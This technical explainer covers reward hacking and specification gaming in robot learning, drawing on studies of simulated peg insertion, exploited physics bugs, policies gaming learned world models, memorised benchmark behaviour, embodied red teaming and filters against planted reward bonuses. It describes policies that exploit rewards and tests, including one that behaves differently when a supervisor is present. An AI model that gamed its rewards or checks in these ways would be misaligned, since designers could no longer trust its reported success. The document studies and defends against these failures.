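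Tang and colleagues instead compared shapes, measuring how far each of 1,000 points on the peg's surface was from the surface the peg would have in its target position. Policies trained with this reward inserted the peg in 88.6% of simulated trials, compared with 54.2% for a reward using points on three axes and 15.4% for one using points on a single axis. The simulator already stored the distances around each shape to calculate contact, so Tang and colleagues suggest preparing them once for both contact and reward. This would save work, but an error in a stored shape would then distort both the physics and the reward.

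To discourage overlaps, they changed how much the algorithm learned from each attempt. A program checked 1,000 points on and inside the peg, found those that had entered the socket, and recorded the greatest depth, $d$. One rule discarded any attempt in which $d$ exceeded 1 mm. The other kept every attempt but multiplied its total reward by

$$w = 1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon),$$

where $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the overlap grows and $\epsilon$ sets how quickly. If $\epsilon$ were 1 mm, an attempt with an overlap of 0.1 mm would keep 90% of its reward, one with 0.5 mm would keep 54% and one with 1 mm would keep 24%.

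Reducing the total reward by a fraction penalises the robot only when the total is positive. Halving a total of −100 gives −50, which would reward the robot for overlapping. The reward in *IndustReal* was minus the logarithm of the average distance between the shapes. If the distance is in metres, this reward is positive whenever the distance is below 1 m, for example 4.6 at 1 cm. Applying the same rule to the FetchPush reward of −1 per decision would encourage the exploit.

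Tang and colleagues trained policies with each rule, with both and with neither, keeping the rest of the method the same. They tested each version in five sets of 1,000 simulated trials:

| What training did about overlaps | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% or less |
| Discarded attempts above 1 mm | 40% or less |
| Reduced the reward as the overlap grew | 40% or less |
| Both | 84.9–87.6% |

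The pattern held under several limits on overlap at test time, from 0.5 mm to no limit. The combined rule clearly helped the robot learn, but the results are weaker evidence that the other policies were cheating. If those policies had mostly succeeded by pushing pegs through walls, their success rates should have been high with no limit and much lower with a limit of 0.5 mm, but they were low in both cases. Overlaps may instead have interfered with training by letting the robot earn rewards for movements that didn't work reliably.

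Tang and colleagues don't explain why neither rule helped much alone, so the following is a guess. Discarding still gives full credit to an overlap of 0.9 mm. Reducing the reward keeps attempts with deep overlaps in the training data but gives them almost no reward, which may also discourage the good movements in them.

### What the hardware results can show

Tang and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. In one test, people placed each part in the gripper and the robot had to insert it using a target position that was off by up to 2 mm in each horizontal direction. In another, the robot located, picked up, carried and inserted the parts itself.

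| Parts | Inserted from the gripper | Inserted after the full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Gears | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Electrical connectors | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The robot had never trained on the connectors. Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole, both real contact problems. A metal peg can't pass through the wall of a socket, so these results are good evidence that the policies had learned a method that didn't depend on overlaps. The results don't show how much the overlap rule contributed, because every policy the researchers tested on the physical arm had been trained with it.

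Developers often add friction and damping to stop simulated bodies from shaking, as Cheney's team did with its vibrating creatures, but this can make policies perform worse on a real robot. Tang and colleagues found that their policies at first stopped well short of their targets on the physical arm. They partly fixed this by removing non-physical friction and damping from the simulation. Damping can therefore remove free energy from a simulation but also teach a policy to expect resistance that a real arm doesn't have.

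### Real physics that the designers forgot

Some surprising solutions rely on physics that also applies to real robots. Lehman and colleagues describe two robot arms that worked around a disabled part, and both movements may have been physically reasonable.

The arm with the disabled gripper comes from Ecarlat and colleagues (2015), who used MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps the best controller it finds for each of many outcomes. The outcomes were the places where the arm could leave a small box. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers prevented the gripper from opening and closing, expecting that the arm could then only push the box clumsily. In one solution, the arm pushed the box towards its own base, brought the gripper close and swept it quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers open, and they gripped the box firmly enough for the arm to carry it to many other positions.

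In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 reach a point in the air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long, so the researchers watched the arm move. A bug had disabled its main motor, so it couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly moved its elbow away from the target, then whipped it back, and the momentum turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target.

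Lehman and colleagues group both stories with cases in which evolution exposes bugs. For OSCAR-6, the bug was the dead motor. The swinging relied on inertia, which every real arm has, though how far a real arm would turn depends on the friction in its base. The gripper case is harder to judge, because a blow might force real fingers apart, leave them shut or break them, depending on how the mechanism holds them.

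The remedy depends on whether the robot exploits false physics or real physics that the designer forgot. More accurate contact forces would stop a creature from bouncing off the inside of the floor, but the swinging arm would still work. The designer has to decide whether that solution is acceptable, as with the pushed can. If the gripper must stay shut, the designer can model the two fingers as a single solid piece. The simulation would then be less like the real gripper, and a policy trained in it would learn nothing about what happens when something strikes the fingers.

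Training on hardware removes simulation errors, but the system can still exploit physical effects that the designers overlooked. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve a physical electronic circuit that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They removed the capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The evolved circuit acted as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the received signal looked steady enough over that period.

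### Varying masses, friction and delays

Even with good contact physics, a simulation can have the wrong mass for a part, the wrong friction for a surface or the wrong delay between a command and the movement. Dynamics randomisation addresses this by drawing new values for them at the start of each attempt. The policy then has to succeed over a range of conditions, which the designer hopes will include the real robot's.

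Randomizing the simulator's physical parameters can make some exploits less rewarding. Suppose a trick for flicking a block onto its target works only when the friction coefficient is between 0.48 and 0.52. With a fixed coefficient of 0.5, the trick always works. If the coefficient is instead drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9 for each attempt, the trick works about 7% of the time, and an ordinary push that succeeds in 60% of attempts earns much more reward.

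An exploit that doesn't depend on exact values will still work when the designer varies them. The energy from a 1 mm overlap lifts a 30 g block 17 cm and an 80 g block 6 cm, so varying the mass within that range wouldn't stop the block from clearing a 5 cm threshold. Varying the table's friction wouldn't help either. The designer would have to vary the contact stiffness or the time step, or measure the overlap directly, as Tang and colleagues did.

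Randomisation can also make a policy less precise. If the delay between a command and the arm's response varies from 0 to 40 milliseconds, a hand moving at 10 cm/s travels up to 4 mm before it responds, about eight times the clearance around the pegs in *IndustReal*. A policy with no information about the delay has to move slowly or search for the hole by touch, even if the delay on the real robot is short and constant.

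OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to turn objects in its fingers, is a well-known use of dynamics randomisation. Tang and colleagues cite that work among projects in which the method took substantial training time and effort, and warn that randomisation may reduce precision. They chose not to randomise the dynamics because they already had good information about how their robot moved, but they varied the starting positions of the arm and the parts. For insertion, they also added errors of up to 1 mm to the positions the policy received.

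The hardware results show that a policy for precise assembly can transfer without dynamics randomisation if the simulator is accurate enough and the training discourages overlaps between simulated parts. They don't show that randomisation would have made the policies worse, since the experiments didn't include a randomised version. Whether to randomise probably depends on what the designer knows. A designer can easily measure the mass of a machined peg, for example, but not the friction of an unfamiliar household object.

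Varying positions in training has limits too, because a policy can still fail outside the range of conditions it was trained on, even when the physics stays the same. In the simulated tests in *IndustReal*, the success rate reached 92.4% with no variation or noise, but fell to 67.9% when the positions of the gear shafts varied twice as widely as they had in training.

### Policies trained inside learned simulators

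A world model can replace a simulator's hand-written physics with its own predictions. In their work on generated robot videos, Li and colleagues list several recent systems that connect such predictions to a robot's actions. DreamZero predicts future video and actions together, and Cosmos Policy adapts a video model to produce actions, future states and estimates of those states' value. In such systems, a mistake in the predicted future can change what the robot does.

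The overlap check from *IndustReal* wouldn't work on a generated video, because it needs the exact shape and position of each part. Someone has to judge from the images whether a hand touched an object or passed through it, and hidden contact and missing depth again make that difficult.

A clear documented case of a policy exploiting a learned simulator comes from the video game Doom. Dharna and colleagues recount that Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to compress images from the game and another to predict how the compressed images would change. They then trained a small controller, entirely inside these predictions, to avoid fireballs thrown by monsters. The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting during some attempts and made partly formed fireballs disappear. This doesn't work in the real game, so a policy that relies on it scores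 well in the model but fails in the game.

Unusually, the controller received the predictor's internal state as well as the predicted images. Ha and Schmidhuber compared this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A robot policy that sees only predicted images would have less information about how to manipulate the model, but it could still find errors by trial and error.

A similar fault could affect a robot arm. A video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always rises after the fingers close around it, might learn that closing the fingers makes the object rise. It might then predict a lift even when the fingers have closed just beside the object. A policy trained on these predictions could earn reward without positioning the fingers accurately. This example is hypothetical, but it follows from the shortage of recorded failures in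 most robot datasets.

Planning makes such errors more likely to matter, even if they are rare. A row in *Specification Gaming Examples* credits Mishra and colleagues (2017) with noting that planners tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the world their model predicts worst. Selection explains why. Write the predicted value of a plan $p$ as

$$\hat{V}(p) = V(p) + e(p),$$

where $V$ is its true value and $e$ is the model's error. A planner that picks the highest $\hat{V}$ favours plans with large positive errors. As an illustration, suppose every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 plans will have a predicted value of about 1.5 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A more thorough search makes the prediction more misleading while the true value stays at 0.

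Researchers can measure this kind of exploitation by running the same policy in the learned model and in the environment that the model imitates, then comparing the success rates. They need to do this before and after training, because a model can be wrong about a policy that hasn't exploited it. Suppose the model predicts 30% success before training, when the true rate is 28%, and 90% after training, when the true rate is 40%. The gap has grown from 2 to 50 percentage points, so training has moved the policy towards situations that the model gets wrong.

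Researchers can also check the predicted videos themselves. Li and colleagues use a second predictive model to measure how surprising a video is, reasoning that impossible movements should be hard to predict. They treat the result only as supporting evidence and say it doesn't guarantee that a video is physically valid. The check may flag movements that are unusual but real, and it will miss mistakes that both models share.

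Shorter predictions accumulate fewer errors. If a model has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, 87% of 100-step predictions will contain at least one, compared with 18% of 10-step predictions. But a short prediction may end before the robot has finished its task, and the designer then needs a reward for partial progress or an estimate of what would have followed. The designer can also run the trained policy on the real robot, record where the predictions were wrong and retrain the model on those recordings. This corrects the errors that the policy exploits, but it requires many of the physical attempts that the learned simulator was meant to avoid.

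## Checking for unintended solutions in simulation

A simulated policy that passes 95% of its attempts may be pushing the block, shoving the table or forcing solid parts through each other, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. A designer can investigate by watching rollouts, logging quantities that aren't in the reward, scoring the attempts with a second success condition, and changing the scene. This order makes sense because the early checks take little effort and suggest what to look for in the later ones.

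### Watching rollouts

When learning programs in StarCraft II handed their units over to the game's own AI, the researchers saw the reward rising and thought training was going well. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that his team noticed this only when they looked at what the programs were doing.

A random sample of rollouts shows what a policy usually does. If an exploit occurs in a share $p$ of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random rollouts is

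$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A designer has to watch 29 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in one attempt in ten. If the exploit occurs in one attempt in a hundred, the designer has to watch 299 rollouts, which takes about 20 minutes at four seconds per rollout.

The highest-scoring rollouts are worth checking separately, because an exploit can score higher than any intended solution could. In another StarCraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, the reward was based on damage to enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields. The programs repeatedly let the shields regenerate and then damaged them again. The total damage in one battle can exceed the enemies' combined health and shields only if something has regenerated, so a designer who had calculated that limit could have spotted the problem from the damage totals.

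When every success earns the same reward, the fastest rollouts are useful to check for unintended solutions. Shortcuts often skip a stage of the task, as when the robot pushed the can without grasping it, so an unusually short attempt may be missing a stage.

A person watching a simulation won't see parts overlapping by half a millimetre, or a table moving if the camera is fixed to it. A simulator can easily render a second view, which helps reveal hidden contact, but small physical errors show up only in numerical measurements.

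### Logging what the reward ignores

A simulator already computes most of the useful numbers. For a pushing or grasping task, a designer can record how far the table moved, the largest contact force, the deepest overlap between solid parts, and whether the gripper ever held the object. Maximum values matter more than averages because a single deep overlap can determine whether an attempt succeeds.

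In this illustrative example, a policy trained on FetchPush with a movable table passes 95 of 100 test attempts. The log below lists six of them, with distances in centimetres and movements measured towards the target.

| Attempt | Distance at start | Block moved in the room | Table moved | Block moved across the table | Gripper touched block | Distance at end | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
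| 1 | 12 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 | no | 1.0 | passed |
| 2 | 18 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 0.1 | no | 1.5 | passed |
| 3 | 25 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 0.3 | no | 3.0 | passed |
| 4 | 9 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 8.1 | yes | 0.8 | passed |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no | 3.0 | passed |
| 6 | 28 | 19.0 | 23.5 | −4.5 | no | 9.0 | failed |

In attempts 1 to 3, the block and the table moved almost exactly the same distance, whether the target was near or far. The gripper never touched the block, so the arm did not push the block and drag the table along with it. The logged positions of the block and table differ in attempts 4 and 6, which rules out a logging mistake that copied the block's position into the table's column.

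The failed attempt is the most informative. The table moved 4.5 cm further than the block, as it would if friction was carrying the block and a hard shove made it slip. If the log also has no overlap deeper than 0.1 mm, the designer can conclude that the arm is using ordinary physics and that the loophole is in the success condition.

Suppose the designer then sorts all 100 attempts and finds that the table carried the block in 82, the block started close enough to pass in 7, the arm pushed the block properly in 6, and the other 5 failed. The policy then succeeded at pushing in 6 of the 93 attempts that needed a push, or about 6%.

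Designers can find an exploit in a log only if it changes something they recorded. If the log omitted the table's position, attempts 1 to 3 would look like good pushes by an arm with a faulty contact sensor.

### Writing a second success condition

Sorting attempts by hand becomes tedious, so the next step is to write a second test and run it on the same saved rollouts. Ideally, its author has read a plain description of the task but hasn't seen the code for the first test. For a pushing task, they might require the gripper to touch the block, the block to cross the table to the target, and the table to move less than 1 cm.

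The designer should watch the attempts on which the two tests disagree. In the example, the second test would reject the 82 shoves. It would also reject the 7 attempts in which the block was already close enough, and for those the designer has to decide whether the fault lies in the second test or in how the simulator places the block.

Two people who write separate tests can make the same mistaken assumption. If both assume that the table stays still, both tests will pass a policy that shoves it. The second test also loses its value if the designer trains on it or uses it to choose among hundreds of trained policies, because either process favours policies that happen to pass it by unintended means.

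### Changing the scene

If a policy depends on some feature of the simulation, changing that feature should make it fail. For the pushing policy above, the designer can fix the table to the floor and rerun the policy without further training. If success falls from 95% to about 13%, the remaining successes are only proper pushes and attempts that started near the target. Changing the lighting or the colour of the block would not expose the problem, because neither affects whether shoving the table works.

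Changes in appearance, position and wording are more useful for detecting memorised movements. The simulated benchmark LIBERO is a common test for vision-language-action models, and most now succeed in over 95% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny changes in the objects' starting positions.

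An arm can pass a grasping test without sensing where the object is if the object's starting position varies too little. Suppose a gripper opens 8 cm wide and an object 3 cm wide starts with its center somewhere along a 4 cm strip. An arm that always closes its fingers around the middle of the strip will catch the object every time. If the strip is 10 cm long, the same movement works half the time.

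Zhou and colleagues took three models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark and tested them with changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Some changes reduced success to zero. When objects in one suite of tasks were moved to new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts.

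The robots' behaviour is better evidence of memorisation than a low score in a new scene, which could mean only that the scene confused the policy. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene and told a model to pick it up, and the arm went to where the dressing usually stood and grasped at the air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm took the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm still fetched the dressing. These are individual demonstrations, so they show how a policy can succeed but not how often it succeeds that way.

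Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models and five of the changes:

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Objects moved or added | New lighting | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
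| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 |

On the original scenes, these models are within about three points of each other. RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning, yet its results are almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's. Rewarding success on the standard scenes does not penalize a policy for relying on what those scenes have in common.

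Fei and colleagues found evidence that some of the high scores on reworded instructions come from models ignoring the instruction. They gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on one suite hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instructions had always specified the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

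Another test provides evidence against the simplest memorisation explanation, that the models blindly replay a fixed movement. When the researchers replaced all camera images with black frames, success rates collapsed. Blind replay should have kept working, although black images are so unlike the training data that they might disrupt any policy. The models probably use the images to recognise a familiar scene and adjust a familiar movement.

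Memorised movements of this kind fit the definition of an exploit even though no reward is involved. If the salad dressing is in the same place in every demonstration, "go to that place" and "find the salad dressing" match the demonstrations equally well, and both pass the success test. The designer wanted the policy to find the salad dressing, but can't tell from the score which behaviour it learned. The remedy is more varied training rather than a new success condition, as with the arm that had only seen targets on the left.

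Fei and colleagues trained a model on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Overall success on their changed scenes rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a new starting pose for the arm rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. This training includes the kinds of change used in the test, so the model's score is no longer comparable with those of models trained without them. The benchmark's official set-up therefore allows training only on the standard scenes, according to *StarVLA-α* (2026).

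Newer models do much better, but still have weak points. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% across all 10,030 changed tasks. Its lowest score was 60.77%, for new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% for starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored only 9.8% with a moved camera. Such a failure may not show in an overall score, so a designer should read the results for each change separately.

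The precision of a success rate also depends on the number of attempts. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official LIBERO-PRO protocol uses 20 attempts at each of ten tasks for every kind of change. With 200 attempts, a policy that succeeds half the time in the long run will usually score between 43% and 57%.

Changes can also interact. If moving the camera cuts success to 60% of its normal level and a new starting pose cuts it to 40%, both together should cut it to 24% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each, and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent. Testing one change at a time will overestimate how well such a policy copes when several things differ at once.

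### Grasping something and grasping the right thing

A single success rate also combines two abilities, making the movement and choosing the right object. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) separated them in a simulated picking task. An apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker lay on a table, and the instruction named the one to grasp.

They recorded three results for each attempt. "Success" meant that the arm held the named object at the end. "Grasp-anything" meant that it had grasped any object at any point, and "reach" meant that the gripper finished within 5 cm of the named object. They trained a small model, SmolVLA, at four levels of difficulty and ran 100 test attempts at each:

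| Where each object could start | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| In its own 8 × 12 cm region | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| In its own 12 × 16 cm region | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm surface | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The smallest regions are similar to those in LIBERO, and the model's success rate there is similar too. The policy seems to have remembered which region belonged to which object, then used the cameras to find the object within that region. The third row suggests that it wasn't just moving to the centre of each region, because the gripper finished within 5 cm of the object in every attempt. Moving to the centre would have achieved this in only about half of them.

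A second experiment by Emukpere and colleagues tested this more directly. They placed each object in three of five small regions during training, then tested the policy with the object in one of the other two. Training had covered every object and every region, but not these pairings. The success rate fell from 44% to 0% and the reach rate from 100% to 2%, while the rate of grasping any object fell only from 57% to 31%.

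Choosing objects at random would have done better. With five objects on the table, about six of the 31 grasps should have been correct by chance, and the probability of getting none right is about one in 1,000. The arm was probably going to where the named object had been in training and picking up whatever was there. A designer who logged only whether the arm grasped an object would have concluded that the policy still worked about a third of the time.

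Emukpere and colleagues conclude that policies can still grasp but no longer connect the words to the object. The held-out pairs support this well, but the last row of the table supports it less well because the arm rarely grasped anything there. Even with a single object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts when the object could be anywhere. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left success at 1–2%. The larger π0.5 reached 6%. The study covers one simple task in simulation, so the balance between the two abilities may differ in other tasks.

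### Searching for loopholes on purpose

Ordinary training reveals only the exploits that a particular policy learned. Quality-diversity search looks for many different ways of doing a task. MAP-Elites, the method that found the arm forcing its gripper open, is one example.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Batra and colleagues searched for different ways for a simulated humanoid to move forward. Batra's team sorted the solutions by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that values near zero for both feet were impossible, since a walking robot has to touch the ground. To see what would happen, they removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. The robot fell over and propelled itself on its hips with both feet almost always in the air.

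A designer could use the same approach to audit a pushing task. The search would sort policies by how far the table moves and how long the gripper touches the block, then look for the most successful policy in each combination. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time without touching the block would reveal, before anyone trained the real policy, that the robot can pass by shoving the table. This requires many more simulations than ordinary training, and it only distinguishes policies by the measures the designer chose. It also doesn't show how likely training is to find the same loophole.

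Another approach keeps the policy fixed and searches for situations where it fails. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, automated the search for instructions that cause failures. They gave a vision-language model, GPT-4o, a picture of the scene and a short task name, and asked for instructions that would be hard for the robot but still possible to carry out. The robot tried them, and the ones it failed to carry out went back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. In each round, the system generated five sets of instructions and kept the most varied one.

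On the CALVIN benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded on 90% of the original instructions and 53% of the new ones. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. The new CALVIN instructions also caused many failures in a second model, GR-1, although the search for them had used only 3D-Diffuser's results. Because the new instructions were chosen to be difficult, these figures don't predict how often a robot would fail with ordinary users.

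Karnik and colleagues were looking for failures, which a success test already reports. To find exploits, a designer could change the aim of the search and look for scenes $z$ that maximise

$$P(\text{first test passes and second test fails} \mid z).$$

$z$ could include starting positions, friction values and table masses. The search would then collect attempts that look successful by one test and wrong by another, and a person could watch them. It would still miss unintended solutions that pass both tests.

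### Filtering what the policy learns from

Researchers can also check for exploits during training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that examines surprising experience before the policy can learn from it.

The method first trains on data that contains no exploits. From this it learns to predict the reward for each action and the total reward that will follow. It can then estimate the value of a simulated attempt as

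$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t + \gamma^n\, \hat{Q}_n,$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\hat{Q}_n$ is the predicted total from step $n$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

When the robot receives a reward that clearly differs from the prediction, the algorithm makes two copies of the policy. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then runs both and scores them with $\hat{G}$, keeping the prediction networks fixed during the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the algorithm discards that experience and restarts the attempt.

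One test used Reacher, a simulated arm that earns more reward the closer its tip is to a target. Opryshko and colleagues added a small hidden region that gave a bonus of 50 if the tip stayed inside it for 15 steps in a row, like holding down a button that corrupts the reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the region is 20 cm from the target, an attempt lasts 50 steps, and each step subtracts the distance in metres from the reward. An arm that stays in the region earns 50 − 10 = 40, while one that moves promptly to the target earns about −1. Ordinary training therefore favours staying in the region. The prediction networks were trained without the bonus, so they score the first arm at −10 and the second at −1, and the algorithm rejects the first arm's experience.

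The standard learning algorithm, TD3, found the bonus whenever a target lay in the hidden region. With the filter, the arm performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The same was true in two simulated walking and running tasks and four small grid worlds, with ten training runs for each. On the three MuJoCo tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

A simpler method did almost as well. Opryshko and colleagues also trained policies on fixed reward predictions from the early data, without the filter. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including Reacher, so the results for the arm show that the filter can block a planted bonus but not that the arm needed it. The filter helped most clearly in a grid world where taking a shortcut lost points only when a supervisor was present. Without the filter, nine of the ten runs there ended up below the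 worst run trained on the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimates are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the filter rejects any experience that would lower the true total by more than $2\epsilon$. Whether the estimates are that accurate depends on the early data. In the robot tasks, random movements almost never triggered the bonus, so the data they produced was clean enough. In the grid worlds, random movements quickly triggered the exploits, so the researchers had to build safe versions of the tasks to collect data.

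The filter also can't reject a behavior if the method already predicts a high reward for it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The flipped Lego brick would probably cause the same problem. If random movements occasionally tipped the brick over, the early data would include the reward for a raised bottom face, and the method would learn to predict that reward for a flip. Later flips would then match the prediction and wouldn't trigger a check.

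## Testing on physical robots

Some exploits disappear on a physical robot, because real solid objects can't pass through each other and real contacts don't create energy. Others work as well on hardware as in simulation. For example, if a test checks only the block's position in the room, an arm strong enough to move a real table can pass by shoving the table the block sits on.

### What hardware changes

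If an arm had learned to bounce a block by exploiting how a simulator pushes overlapping objects apart, the same movement would fail on a real table. The low score would show the problem.

Furniture may also be harder to move than the designer assumed. Suppose a table weighs 2 kg in the simulation and 20 kg in the laboratory, with a friction coefficient of 0.4 against the floor in both. Sliding it takes about 8 N in the simulation and about 78 N in the laboratory. The real arm may stall, which ends the exploit, or it may move the table and pull a cable or tip over a glass.

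Collisions have consequences too. The average force that stops a moving hand is

$$F = \frac{m v^2}{2d},$$

where $m$ is the hand's effective mass, $v$ its speed and $d$ the distance over which it stops. With illustrative values of 3 kg, 1 m/s and 2 mm, the force is 750 N. A simulated gripper can take that blow thousands of times. A real finger may bend or a camera mount may slip, and every later trial then runs on a slightly different robot.

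Testing on physical robots doesn't correct a faulty success condition. In *QT-Opt* (2018), real robot arms learned to pick objects out of a bin, with a reward of 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end. In one recorded grasp, the policy knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. *QT-Opt* presents this as a useful strategy, and it probably is when the bottle is closed, but with an open bottle the same movement would spill the ketchup and still earn full reward. The evidence is first-hand and includes pictures, but it doesn't show how often the policy did this.

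Real sensors add loopholes that exact simulator coordinates don't have. Opryshko and colleagues modelled one in simulation, based on failures of motion sensors in real legged robots. When the contact force exceeded 400 while the robot was moving forward fast enough, the simulated fault added ten times that force to the reward, so one hard impact earned a bonus of more than 4,000. A robot arm could hypothetically face a similar fault if it relied on a wrist force sensor to detect whether it was holding something. Pressing the hand against the side of a bin might then register as a heavy object.

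The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers is a real case of a physical system exploiting the way it was measured, though not in manipulation. According to Dharna and colleagues, its score was almost perfect. The researchers discovered the problem when they examined the output with an oscilloscope, which had played no part in the scoring, and saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly.

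### The hardware test of SimpleVLA-RL

The model that learned to push a can in simulation came from a project that also tested policies on hardware. For each task, Li, Zuo and colleagues used 1,000 simulated demonstrations and no real-world training data. They ran the model on two physical arms, both before and after tuning it by reward in simulation. For comparison, they also tested another model, RDT, which had only imitated demonstrations. The tables were uncluttered, the backgrounds were new to the models, and each task had 50 trials:

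| Task | RDT | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Bowls | 60% | 38% | 70% |
| Place Empty Cup | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Pick Bottle | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Click Bell | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 23.5% | 17.5% | 38.5% |

The averages before and after tuning correspond to 35 and 77 successes in 200 trials, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The result for a single task can be much weaker. On Place Empty Cup, successes rose from one to five.

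The paper's text and table disagree in places. The text gives the success rate on Stack Bowls before tuning as 32%, while the table gives 38%. The table is probably right, because its average is correct only with 38%, and 32 is the gain in percentage points. The text also lists Handover Block as one of the four tasks, where the table has Place Empty Cup. Whichever task it was, the tuned model succeeded in 10% of attempts on hardware. In simulation, it had succeeded in 94.2% of attempts at placing an empty cup and 57.8% at handing over a block, so the drop was either 84 or 48 points. On Stack Bowls, the success rate fell only from 75.8% in simulation to 70% on hardware.

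A large drop might suggest that the policy had exploited the simulator, but ordinary imprecision could also cause it. Li, Zuo and colleagues explain that in Pick Bottle the bottle falls over if the arm isn't perfectly aligned on its first try. A policy that uses the intended method could therefore fail most of its trials.

The test also doesn't show whether pushing the can would work on physical robots. Li, Zuo and colleagues reported pushing instead of grasping in "move can pot" and in tasks where the robot places one object to the left or right of another. None of these was among the four physical tasks, and an arm can't stack bowls just by pushing one across the table. Testing this would require running the can task on the real arms and recording whether the robot pushed or carried the can in each success. Pushing would probably transfer fairly well, since it relies on ordinary friction,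 but a can that slides smoothly in simulation might tip over on a real surface.

### Judging a physical attempt

A simulator can check the final state against a rule because it has the position of every object. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, lists such checks as available only in simulation. It also finds that methods that need few resources, give a verdict early and can be frequently used tend to be less trustworthy.

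In large grasping experiments, the robot has to label its own attempts, because nobody can watch hundreds of thousands of them. The simplest check measures the gap between the gripper's fingers after they close. If the gap is more than about 1 cm, something is probably between them. This check misses thin objects, and it can count a grasp as successful when the gripper has closed on the edge of the bin or a finger has jammed.

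Comparing images avoids some of these mistakes. In the kind of test *QT-Opt* used, the robot drops whatever it is holding, and a program compares pictures of the scene with and without the object. If the gripper is holding the edge of the bin, nothing falls, so the grasp doesn't count as a success. But a change in lighting or a knock that moves the bin could look like a dropped object, and the program could miss a small object that lands out of sight.

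Even a perfect drop test doesn't check which object the robot picked up. Suppose a bin holds one object that the robot can grasp 95% of the time and nine that it can grasp half the time. If the robot puts every object back, a policy that always picks the easy one scores 95%, while one that chooses at random scores 54.5%. *QT-Opt* acknowledges this risk. It reports that the robots didn't keep choosing the same object, and it includes a second test in which a robot emptied a bin of 28 objects without putting any back. The success rate was 96% when the robots returned the objects. Without replacement, it was 88% over the first 20 attempts and 76% over all 30. The last few objects were usually very small and often stuck in a corner that the arm couldn't reach, so the later decline isn't evidence of an exploit.

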